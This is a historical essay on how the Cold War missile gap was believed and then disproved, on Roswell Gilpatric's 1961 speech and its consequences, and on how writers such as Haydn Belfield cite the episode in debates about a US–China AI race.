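# Gilpatric's 1961 speech on the missile gap and its use in arguments about a US–China AI race

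## How the missile gap was believed in and then disproved, 1957–1961

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said publicly that the United States held nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union. Since 1957 many Americans had feared a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and there was no defence against them. A few weeks before Gilpatric spoke, the US intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to a small fraction of earlier figures, based on satellite photographs and other new intelligence. Some writers on artificial intelligence now cite the episode to argue that better intelligence could weaken claims of a race with China.

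### Where the belief came from

The fear began with a real Soviet lead in missile testing. On 26 August 1957 Moscow announced a successful ICBM test, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Meanwhile, American missiles were publicly failing on the launch pad. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and documents on the missile gap, Bird and Bird list the Soviet test successes among the causes of the misperception, along with Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence, biased analysis and deceptive announcements from Moscow.

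The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the predicted size of the Soviet missile force to an earlier scare about bombers. In 1956 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed aircraft and concluded that the Moscow factory built them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Sputnik was launched during this dispute, and the agencies dropped the bomber forecast. In November 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it ran a crash programme. Kaplan finds no solid evidence for the figure, which Air Force intelligence had in effect carried over from the bomber forecast. At that point the United States planned to have 65 of its own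 Atlas missiles ready in 1961.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to sustain belief in the missile gap. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. That June, even two of the CIA's own missile analysts accepted the boast as fact in an internal paper.

Western intelligence services had few ways to check on the Soviet missile programme. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s the services had no agent with access to the programme. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) reported that Soviet crews moved missile equipment at night, that officials withheld even the names of test centres already printed in the Western press, and that a system of masking addresses hid where missile personnel were stationed.

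Several groups in Washington had reasons to welcome a high estimate of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force could use it to argue for a large missile force of its own, since every Soviet missile was also a target. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, the company that made the Atlas missile. In the summer of 1958 he told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. The agency had counted six tests, and a committee under an Air Force colonel found nothing to support Lanphier's higher number. The committee suspected that his sources had mixed in tests of shorter-range missiles.

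Self-interest only partly explains the belief in the gap. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had their own interest in low estimates of Soviet missiles. Kaplan reports that others discounted their estimates partly for that reason, though these turned out to be the closest. Many people who believed in the gap were also sincere and badly informed. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. RAND's analysts then saw only Air Force numbers, and they thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 missiles.

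### The estimates

The intelligence agencies set out the official view in National Intelligence Estimates, which gave their agreed judgements and recorded dissents in footnotes. From late 1959 the agencies counted launchers as well as missiles, because a missile could not be fired without a launch site.

They had also begun to doubt the crash programme. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to reach 30 to 40 ICBM tests by July 1959. When the panel met in August, the total was 25, and it concluded that the pace was "deliberate". Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. To suspicious senators, this seemed like a change of method made to get a better result. Dulles spent a long day before them trying to explain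 that the evidence had changed too.

The State Department later published several of these estimates, with secret passages removed. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies expected 140–200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Six months later they could not agree on a figure. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* contains three alternative Soviet programmes, which would reach 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, and records which agency preferred which. The agencies all agreed that nobody had positively identified an operational launch site outside the test ranges.

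| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | none agreed; CIA between the Air Force and the Army and Navy | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 (present strength) | 10–25 | about 50 | no dissent |
| CIA count made years later | 4 | | |

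Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND in 1961, later made the figure of four widely known. That count was made with hindsight, after the CIA had studied the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s. The September range was a judgement about what might exist, including what nobody had yet seen. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explains both ends of the range. The low end allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers, some at the Tyuratam test centre in Kazakhstan and some at one operational complex, perhaps Plesetsk in the north. The high end allowed for a few more complexes that might be operating undetected. The count and the range therefore measure somewhat different things, but even the low end of the range was more than double the later count.

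### What changed the estimate

Before 1960 the best source on Soviet missiles was the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane. It photographed Tyuratam in August 1957 and gave analysts their first good look at a Soviet ICBM launch pad, but it could not search the whole country. According to a CIA calculation of July 1960, reprinted in *Corona* (Ruffner 1995), usable photographs from the previous eighteen months of flights covered about 13.6% of the land suitable for long-range missiles. In the eight areas that the agencies most wanted to search, the share was 3.6%.

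Politics limited the flights as much as geography did. President Eisenhower had stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviets had protested and he hoped for an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, and the overflights ended. His targets included suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose once-secret history Bird and Bird also reprint, think the mission would have identified launch facilities at both.

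Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite programme, returned usable film in August 1960 after more than a year of failures. That single mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together, but it could not settle the missile gap question by itself. Only about a quarter of the coverage was free of cloud, analysts could not make out objects smaller than about 20 to 30 feet across, and the pictures held no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, photographed part of Plesetsk. The most important pictures came in the summer of 1961, when analysts positively identified three ICBM complexes, at Yur'ya, Yoshkar-Ola and Verkhnyaya Salda, and listed Kostroma and Plesetsk as possible ones.

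Analysts identified the new complexes in the forests by comparing them with Tyuratam, the Soviet missile test centre. Tyuratam had two massive launch areas, A and B, where trains brought the missile to the pad. In late 1959 Soviet engineers began building a simpler one, Area C, with a pair of pads that a missile reached by road. The new complexes had paired, road-served pads of the same kind.

This likeness confirmed that the sites were for ICBMs and also indicated which missile they were for. The Soviet ICBM then in service, which Americans called the SS-6, was about twice as bulky as an Atlas, depended on railways and used fuel that could not be stored in it for long. The analysts concluded that Area C suited a smaller successor, whose progress they tracked through electronic signals from the test range. Of 39 launch operations at Tyuratam between January and mid-September 1961, 26 involved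 new vehicles, and only about half of those went generally well. The agencies did not expect the new missile to be ready before the latter half of 1962. If they were right, the complexes in the photographs were being built for a missile that did not yet work, and finding them was a reason to lower the count of launchers that could already fire. Reaching that conclusion required the test signals as well as the photographs.

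Similar evidence had come from an accident in October 1960, when a new missile exploded on the pad at Tyuratam. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet rocket forces, died that day, and Moscow radio attributed his death to an air crash. CIA analysts worked out what had happened from unusual flights into the area and later reports from agents. Launches in February and March 1961 then confirmed that a second type of ICBM existed, which weakened the old assumption that Moscow would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

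The human source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who met British and American officers from April 1961. According to a CIA report of 16 May, he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically non-existent. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The report made clear to Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's two leading missile analysts, how little evidence of ICBM production or deployment three years of urgent searching had produced.

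Penkovsky's reports did little to change the official estimate. In the CIA text of the June estimate, a footnote relays very similar remarks from an unnamed clandestine source, who dismissed claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk", but the main figure stayed at 50–100. This caution was understandable, because a single informant could have been mistaken or planted, and satellites had not yet produced the pictures that would later support him.

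By September the separate lines of evidence agreed. General Charles Cabell, the CIA's acting director, told President Kennedy that the estimate of 50–100 was "probably too high". *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* also gave the new explanation, that Soviet leaders could have deployed many more of the first missiles but had seen how cumbersome they were and chosen to wait for something better. The outside panel met again and concluded that no more than 25 pads were operational. On 21 September the agencies issued their revised estimate.

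### Proving an absence

The agencies' main difficulty throughout was showing that something did not exist. In an August 1960 footnote, the Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were discarding good information. He argued that much of the evidence was negative, meaning that people had looked for missiles and not found them, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to overestimates. CIA analysts had calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, and activity on that scale should have left traces.

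The Air Force replied that coverage was too thin for the lack of confirmation to mean much. In its dissent to the June 1961 estimate, its intelligence chief wrote that, given Soviet secrecy, nobody should expect to find more than a small part of the programme. The majority could not decide whether the lack of confirmation reflected poor coverage and good Soviet security or meant that there was little to find. The State Department's intelligence chief wanted policymakers to have the worst case as well. He thought 75–125 launchers probable, but would not exclude 200.

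Failure to find something is only as informative as the search was likely to succeed. By September the agencies claimed good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM deployment was most likely, and they had their five confirmed or possible complexes. A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration and not as anything the agencies did, shows how far that goes. Suppose that the search had an even chance of catching each complex, and that catching or missing one had no bearing on the others. With *N* complexes in existence, the chance of finding five or fewer is the number of ways to pick at most five out of *N*, divided by 2 to the power *N*:

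- With 25 complexes it is 68,406 in 33,554,432, or about 0.2%.
- With 15 complexes it is about 15%.
- With 10 complexes it is 638 in 1,024, or about 62%.

Half coverage is therefore strong evidence against a very large hidden force. It is much weaker evidence against the June estimate of 50–100 launchers, which the agencies had thought would involve 10 to 15 operational complexes. Lowering that estimate to 10–25 also depended on how many of the five sites were working. Three were under construction and Kostroma was little more than a clearing, which leaves Plesetsk. If ten operational complexes had existed, the chance of seeing one or none of them would have been 11 in 1,024, about 1%. The lower estimate therefore depended mainly on the judgement that the new sites could not yet fire, which was based on evidence from the test range.

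The calculation is weak because it assumes that each complex would be seen or missed independently of the others. A satellite photographs long strips of ground, cloud hides whole regions at a time, and complexes on the same railway line are likely to be seen or missed together. If the Soviet Union had put all 25 in one region, the chance of missing them all would have been closer to one in two than to one in five hundred. The agencies may also have been wrong about where to look, since nobody had suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma before the photographs came in. Penkovsky's reports and the test-range signals were valuable partly because they didn't depend on the weather or on guessing where the missiles were. The satellites had not yet confirmed the only actual SS-6 deployment site, Plesetsk, which was not firmly identified until 1962.

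### What the September estimate left standing

The Air Force did not accept the new figure. Its intelligence chief put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers in mid-1961, rising to about 100 a year later and 250 by mid-1963. Ruffner prints most of the chief's reasons. The chief argued that the Soviet Union was still test-firing the SS-6, which had a good record and had been fit for deployment for more than eighteen months. He thought the simpler pads could perhaps take the SS-6, in which case some of the new complexes might be usable at once. He also argued that Soviet foreign policy was so aggressive that there had to be real strength behind it.

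The Air Force's argument about the pads was serious. The majority agreed that the conversion was technically feasible, but thought it would have meant redesigning much of the equipment for handling and fuelling the missile. The argument from foreign policy was much weaker, because the Soviets would have behaved the same way if they were bluffing, and Penkovsky had described a bluff. Still, the new evidence had led even the Air Force to cut its estimate from at least 120 launchers to about 50 in three months.

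The majority still considered the Soviet Union a serious threat. They estimated that it had 250–300 operational launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. This was essentially the June figure, but they were now more confident in it because they had firmly identified about 50 fixed sites with some 200 pads between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. The same intelligence that disproved the gap in ICBMs therefore confirmed the danger to Western Europe. The majority also wrote that even the small ICBM force was a grave threat to a number of American cities, and that bombers and submarines added to it.

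They also expected the low number to be temporary. The State Department text describes the small ICBM force as a plateau between two generations of missile and forecasts 75–125 operational launchers by mid-1963. The CIA later counted 91 for that date.

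## What Gilpatric said at Hot Springs and what followed

### The months before the speech

The Pentagon's civilian leaders had doubted the missile gap for about half a year before the intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961. In early February, weeks after taking office, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave Pentagon correspondents a background briefing, which meant they could use what he told them but not name him. According to Richard Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, when they asked about the gap, McNamara replied that there was none, and that if there was one, it heavily favoured the United States.

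This embarrassed President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap in his 1958 Senate race and again in 1960. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* (1961) reported that a Republican Party newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". At a news conference on 8 February, Kennedy said it would be premature to judge whether there was a gap. Reeves calls this a lie, which is probably too harsh. Kennedy had a political motive for delay, but the intelligence agencies had not yet agreed on a figure for Soviet launchers. Kahan and Long's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972) concludes that the new administration could not yet dismiss the possibility of a substantial Soviet missile programme.

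Gilpatric later said he had changed his mind in February or March 1961. He told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and McNamara had found that the gap was in America's favour, whether they compared megatons, missile numbers, accuracy or reliability. He may have remembered this as clearer than it was, since the official estimate of Soviet ICBMs stayed much too high until September. But they didn't need an exact count to know that the United States was ahead overall, because bombers carried most of its nuclear explosive power and it had far more of them than the Soviet Union.

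Edward R. Murrow, the former broadcaster who now ran the US Information Agency, made the same point in March in a memorandum to Gilpatric and McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, titled *U.S. Public Position on our Defense Capability* (1961). He warned that many opinion leaders abroad thought the United States was behind. He wanted the administration to avoid any suggestion of overall weakness, whatever its current defence review found, and, if the facts allowed, to claim a clear margin of superiority in warheads and the means of delivering them. The missile gap would then matter less, because it concerned only one means of delivery. Gilpatric, McNamara and their colleague Paul Nitze made statements along these lines over the following months, and Gilpatric regarded his October speech as their culmination.

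### The speech

Gilpatric spoke to the Business Council, a group of corporate executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia. Time printed long excerpts and noted that the State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech.

Gilpatric began with Berlin. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and Khrushchev had threatened to sign a peace treaty with the East German government by the end of 1961, which would have put the Western powers' access to the city in doubt. The Berlin Wall had gone up in August. Gilpatric listed the American response, including the call-up of some 150,000 reservists, but said the country's real strength was "more broadly based".

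Gilpatric said the United States had 600 heavy bombers that could reach the Soviet Union, and many medium bombers that could do so by refuelling in the air. He said aircraft carriers and land-based forces overseas could deliver hundreds of megatons more. He put the total number of nuclear delivery vehicles in the tens of thousands. That total included tactical weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, so it was much larger than the force that could strike the Soviet Union from American soil.

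Gilpatric's most important claim was about second-strike capability, the nuclear force a country could still use after being attacked. He described the American second strike as "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". People who believed in the missile gap had feared that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground and leave too few to retaliate. Citing a larger total of American weapons would not have answered that fear, because even a large force can be vulnerable to a surprise attack.

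That comparison depended on the size of the Soviet force, but *Time*'s excerpts contain no count of Soviet missiles and no mention of satellites. Gilpatric did hint that the US government had its own information. In a line quoted by the history website Real Time 1960s, he said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value. His listeners in Virginia had no way to check his claim, but Soviet leaders did, since they knew how few ICBMs they had.

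Washington may also have given Moscow more detail indirectly. In a later letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, held by the National Library of Medicine, a correspondent at Columbia University recalled that American officials had backed up the speech with detailed briefings to NATO governments, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them. This is one person's recollection, but it would explain how a speech containing so little evidence could have convinced Moscow.

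Gilpatric also announced that more weapons were coming. The administration had sped up deliveries of Polaris ballistic missile submarines and the development of a better missile for them. It had also expanded production capacity for Minuteman, the new American ICBM. He justified the buildup by saying that the Soviet Union was likely to improve its own forces.

### Purposes and authorship

Gilpatric explained his aims 25 years later in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). He wanted to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready for any threat in the Berlin area, and to win the NATO allies over to "flexible response", the doctrine that the alliance should have enough conventional forces to meet a limited attack without immediately resorting to nuclear weapons. He did not mention calming an arms race.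 His memory of his motives may have shifted by then, but his account fits the speech, which opens with Berlin and contains a long passage on conventional forces.

Gilpatric advertised American nuclear superiority to win support for conventional forces. He argued in the speech that a country with only "the big ones" would have to choose between general war and retreat whenever an opponent made a small move. The nuclear figures also reassured allies who might have suspected that Washington wanted more troops because it had lost confidence in its nuclear weapons. Gilpatric flew to Europe straight afterwards to meet the British, Italian and West German defence ministers, and he thought that being able to publish the data had made those talks easier.

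Gilpatric described the drafting as an effort by the whole national security side of the administration. Bundy and others, such as Adam Yarmolinsky, one of McNamara's assistants, prepared parts of the text. McNamara and Gilpatric then worked on it, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes, and Kennedy read it in advance. Gilpatric did not mention the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote in his book *The Doomsday Machine* of "my draft passages for the Gilpatric speech", as quoted by OpEdNews. The two accounts are compatible, since Gilpatric's list was not complete and a consultant could easily have written passages that reached him through Yarmolinsky or Bundy. The speech was the administration's message whoever wrote the first draft, because so many senior people revised and approved it.

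### The Soviet reply, the giant bomb and Berlin

Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, responded by accusing the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". This was propaganda, but Kahan and Long think real fear lay behind it. The Soviet Union had few missiles, all at unprotected sites, and their best protection was the secrecy of their location. By exposing the missile gap, the United States revealed that it could locate those missiles as well as count them. A country that can find all of its opponent's missiles might hope to destroy them in a first strike. So although Gilpatric had talked about retaliation, a statement meant to deter could sound like a threat.

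On 30 October, nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, later known as the Tsar Bomba. It is easy to take this as a reply to Gilpatric, but the dates rule that out:

- Khrushchev told the weapon designer Andrei Sakharov to develop a 100-megaton bomb on 10 July, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.
- When Moscow announced at the end of August that it would resume nuclear testing, it also spoke of work on bombs of that size, as Time reported.
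- On 17 October, Khrushchev told the Communist Party's congress that the test series would probably end with a 50-megaton explosion at the end of the month. The Marxists Internet Archive has the text.
- The White House (1961) asked the Soviet Union that same day to reconsider.

Gilpatric spoke four days later, when the administration already knew that the test was coming. His speech did not influence the decision to build or test the bomb.

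Khrushchev's report to the congress also complicates the claim that Gilpatric ended the Berlin crisis. In it, Khrushchev said he would not insist on signing the peace treaty by 31 December if the Western powers showed readiness to settle the German question. A day before Gilpatric spoke, The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961) judged the report "comparatively reassuring" on Berlin and credited the West's firmness in recent months. Bird and Bird write that the new intelligence estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the crisis was nearing its peak. But the estimate was secret, and Khrushchev had already relaxed his deadline by the time Gilpatric made its main conclusion public. The speech may have discouraged him from reviving the deadline, but that is much harder to show.

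OpEdNews suggests that the speech made matters worse in Berlin and contributed to the confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall. It dates the confrontation to 22 October, the day after Gilpatric spoke, which leaves very little time for the speech to have caused it.

The speech took away an argument Khrushchev had been using. He had told the congress that the socialist side was stronger, and that even if the two sides were equal, as Kennedy said, the West would be unwise to threaten war. Gilpatric publicly denied that they were equal. Administration officials believed this was necessary. Kahan and Long quote Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, as saying that officials had concluded Khrushchev might bring the world close to war if he thought Americans still believed in the missile gap.

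### The missiles in Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. American reconnaissance discovered them that October, and the two countries came close to war before he withdrew them. Historians disagree about how much the speech contributed to his decision to send them.

The historian Timothy Naftali made a strong case for the speech's influence at a 2011 panel, published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Drawing on Soviet records, he argued that Khrushchev had bluffed because he was weak and feared an American attack. After the Americans publicly exposed the bluff, Khrushchev told the Soviet leadership that the United States would now use its strength to extract concessions, as he had tried to do himself. He responded by pressuring the United States around the world, which Naftali believes led to the missile crisis.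 Naftali also noted that nobody in the administration seems to have proposed telling Khrushchev privately, although the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him.

CIA analysts had reached a partly similar view in *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964). They thought Khrushchev wanted the bases above all for their effect on the balance of power. By autumn 1961, they wrote, he could see that American leaders knew they were ahead and intended to publicize their lead and increase it. A Soviet source whom the analysts considered reliable reported that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance by the end of the year.

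Cuba offered a quick way to do so. The analysts put the Soviet ICBM force in spring 1962 at fewer than 50 operational launchers, but the Soviet Union had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach most American cities from Cuba. Forty launchers there would increase the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the mainland United States by more than half, and the Soviet Union could not have built 40 more ICBMs by the autumn, however much it spent. This is evidence of a link between the imbalance and the Cuban decision, but it does not show what effect announcing the imbalance had. Khrushchev had known the true size of his force all along, and the United States would have been building missiles whether or not Gilpatric had spoken.

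The same Soviet source also said that frustration over Germany and Berlin was the largest consideration in Khrushchev's decision to change the balance. Kahan and Long agree that the balance was the main motive, but they add that he was concerned about American bases near the Soviet Union and his standing in the Kremlin, and that he wanted to protect Cuba. In April 1961 Kennedy had backed a failed invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev himself said he sent the missiles because of that invasion.

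The CIA analysts also gave a reason to doubt that American toughness provoked Khrushchev. They thought American restraint had encouraged him. Kennedy had not sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion and had accepted the Berlin Wall, so Khrushchev concluded that Washington would probably accept missiles in Cuba as well. In this account, he acted because he doubted American resolve despite the country's apparent military strength, and Gilpatric's speech had been convincing only about that strength.

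Some writers claim far more than the evidence supports. An article in The Press Democrat, *Ellsberg and the threat of nuclear war*, describes the speech as spurring a humiliated Khrushchev to retaliate in Cuba. According to the catalogue entry for *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an online excerpt from Ellsberg's book, Ellsberg admitted to "greasing the skids" toward the crisis, which is a more reasonable description. The speech made Khrushchev's bluff useless by exposing it in front of his allies and rivals, and this probably made a quick fix more attractive. But the actual imbalance, the dispute over Berlin and the American missile programme also pushed him that way, and nobody can say what he would have done without the speech.

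A private message might have humiliated Khrushchev less, but it would also have ended his bluff, and he would still have had to decide what to do about his weakness. It also could not have served Gilpatric's other purpose, which was to reach the NATO allies. Naftali called the question of how best to tell Khrushchev an "imponderable".

### The build-up on both sides

The Kennedy administration continued its missile build-up unchanged after officials publicly disowned the missile gap that had helped to justify it. Kahan and Long report that Kennedy's first defence plan had tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled Minuteman production capacity. McNamara later called the programme a "hedge" against the possibility that the Soviet Union would use its production capacity to acquire a large ICBM force after all.

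The administration did resist the Air Force. Gilpatric recalled in 1986 that the service first talked of several thousand Minuteman missiles and eventually asked for money for 2,000. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000, which the Air Force found very hard to take. When Arthur Goldberg, the Secretary of Labor, went to the missile sites to settle strikes, Air Force officers lobbied him so effectively that he took their case straight to Kennedy. Kennedy told Gilpatric he would ignore the advice. Gilpatric, who had once helped run the Air Force, said its officers regarded him as a turncoat.

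He thought part of the Air Force's motive was to keep up with the Navy, whose Polaris submarines were giving it a larger share of the nuclear mission. That motive did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. The lower estimate may still have helped McNamara resist Air Force pressure, because it left fewer targets for a very large force, but Gilpatric did not give this as a reason for the figure of 1,000.

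Kennedy asked McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles when the Soviet Union had fewer than expected. According to Naftali, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a major new Soviet programme that would leave the United States behind four years later. There was also a serious military argument. Missiles take years to build, and the September estimate measured only current Soviet strength. It could not rule out later growth, which the agencies expected. But this argument sets no upper limit. Uncertainty about the future could have justified 2,000 missiles as easily as 1,000, and a large American force gave the Soviet Union a reason to build the missiles that the force was meant to guard against.

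The new intelligence did change how the administration saw the Soviet threat. Naftali says officials began to worry less about a direct attack and more about subversion in poorer countries. The administration therefore shifted some of its effort to other forms of competition. In early 1962 it set up a special group on counterinsurgency, and it continued to build up conventional forces.

The Soviet Union eventually built the large force that Americans had feared in the late 1950s. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972), a National Intelligence Estimate, put that force at 1,527 operational ICBM launchers and 516 missile launchers on submarines as of 1 October 1972. The Soviet Union now had more ICBMs than the United States but still could not disarm it. US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union would need several times as many SS-9s, its most suitable missile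 for the purpose, to pose a serious threat to the Minuteman force as a whole.

To explain this growth, they wrote that Soviet leaders had recognised in the early 1960s that their intercontinental forces were "conspicuously inferior" and had set out to achieve at least rough parity. The leaders had also wanted enough missiles for many to survive an American first strike. Both aims fit the view that American superiority, and perhaps the public declaration of it, drove the Soviet build-up. But some of that growth would have happened anyway. According to Naftali, Khrushchev had decided in late 1959 to cut conventional forces and invest in strategic missiles that would take years to develop. Kaplan, speaking on the same panel, said that the American decision to build 1,000 ICBMs may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, but acknowledged that others think it would have built its missiles regardless.

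## How writers on AI use the case

### The race narrative

Writers who compare AI with the missile gap are mostly arguing against a race narrative, which holds that the United States and China are racing to advanced AI and that slowing down would hand China the win. Three former senior US security officials, Joseph Dunford, Frances Townsend and Michael Morell, made that claim in 2026 in The Daily Signal's *AI Isn’t the Future of Our National Security. It’s the Present*. They called the American margin "razor-thin" and predicted that countries which move now will gain compounding advantages, while those that hesitate will fall behind for good. They argued that Washington can either build data centres and power supplies faster or hand China the advantage. Most of their evidence concerns how useful AI already is to the military. For example, two American companies used it to take a cruise missile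 from concept to flight-tested hardware in 16 weeks. Such evidence is a good reason to care who leads, but it doesn't show how close China is.

Some people think even a small lead could decide the race, because they expect AI to take over AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace. The country that gets there first pulls further ahead until it can build weapons that disarm its rivals while suffering little damage itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anyone who accepts this will still worry after learning that the United States is ahead, since a lead of months is easy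 to lose. By contrast, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of a few months meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb the technology.

Others start from the premise that the United States is ahead, and argue mainly for restricting what China can buy. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and already have far more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It said their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

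As with the missile gap, some of the people raising the alarm stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a large role to a national commission on AI that reported in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. It warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. *Do We Have an AI Gap?*, a commentary on the technology site Techstrong, compares such warnings to the missile gap, as a rallying cry that justifies bigger budgets. The comparison is fair, but people who stand to gain from a claim are sometimes right, as the Army and Navy were about Soviet missiles.

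People who believe the US and China are in an AI race also draw on the late 1950s. In *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) calls an AI model trained in China the modern equivalent of Sputnik. Sputnik was a real achievement, but it did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

### Belfield's two mistaken races

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, made the most detailed use of the case in *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that during both the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing an expansionist totalitarian state, and so pushed for a "sprint". He uses the word for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year.

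Neither rival was sprinting. Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, partly because his advisers thought it would take three or four years and come too late for the war. Belfield dates the Soviet decision against a big ICBM build-up to 1958. He concludes that the American sprints mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, by perhaps a decade for the bomb and five years for ICBMs.

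He fears that people who work on AI, including on its safety, will repeat the mistake. They might come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a rival has more than about a 10% chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). They would then back an American sprint costing around $84 billion a year. If China was not sprinting, they would have rushed a dangerous technology into existence for no good reason, before its safety problems were solved.

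The claim about timing is the weakest step in the argument. According to Belfield's own timeline, the United States was already testing an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test. The Kennedy administration also kept building missiles after it had abandoned the claim of a gap. Fear of Soviet missiles probably made the American programme bigger and faster, but the five-year figure is a guess. The Soviet Union had not given up competing either, since Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to invest in later missiles.

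Gilpatric's speech plays only a small part in the essay. Belfield lists it as a signal to Moscow that Washington knew there was no gap, and treats it as a provocation that may have worsened the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He counts the Tsar Bomba as part of the immediate Soviet response, although Moscow had planned that test months earlier. He could make his argument about AI without the speech, since it depends only on the false belief in a gap and the weapons that people built because of it.

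Belfield also writes that an intelligence estimate of 7 June 1961 found only four Soviet ICBMs. The June estimate gave 50–100 launchers. The figure of four comes from a much later CIA count, which Belfield took from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg compared those four missiles with about forty American ones and got a ratio of ten to one. With the September estimate of 10–25, the ratio would be between 1.6 and 4 to one.

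Even 25 Soviet launchers would not have made a missile gap, so Belfield's main point still holds. But the error makes intelligence look more decisive than it was, because no single number settled the argument in 1961.

### The three lessons

Belfield's first lesson is to make sure you are in a race. He writes that people should be highly confident a rival has begun a sprint before they support one. He suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, tracking government spending and the location and use of compute, and using spies and cyber espionage.

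Belfield's second lesson is to be careful when people insist on secrecy. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning in 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and officials used the threat of deportation to stop him telling colleagues why. Belfield adds that secrecy around the 1961 estimate kept the missile gap myth alive. That is an exaggeration, because Gilpatric publicly announced the main conclusion a month after the agencies reached it. Secrecy had done more harm earlier, when it kept the CIA's estimates from RAND's analysts, and this would have been a better example.

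Belfield's third lesson is that scientists should not give up their power too easily, because governments cannot sprint without them. A reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts can decline to join the advocacy when others call a race inevitable, and can leave once they learn there is no race.

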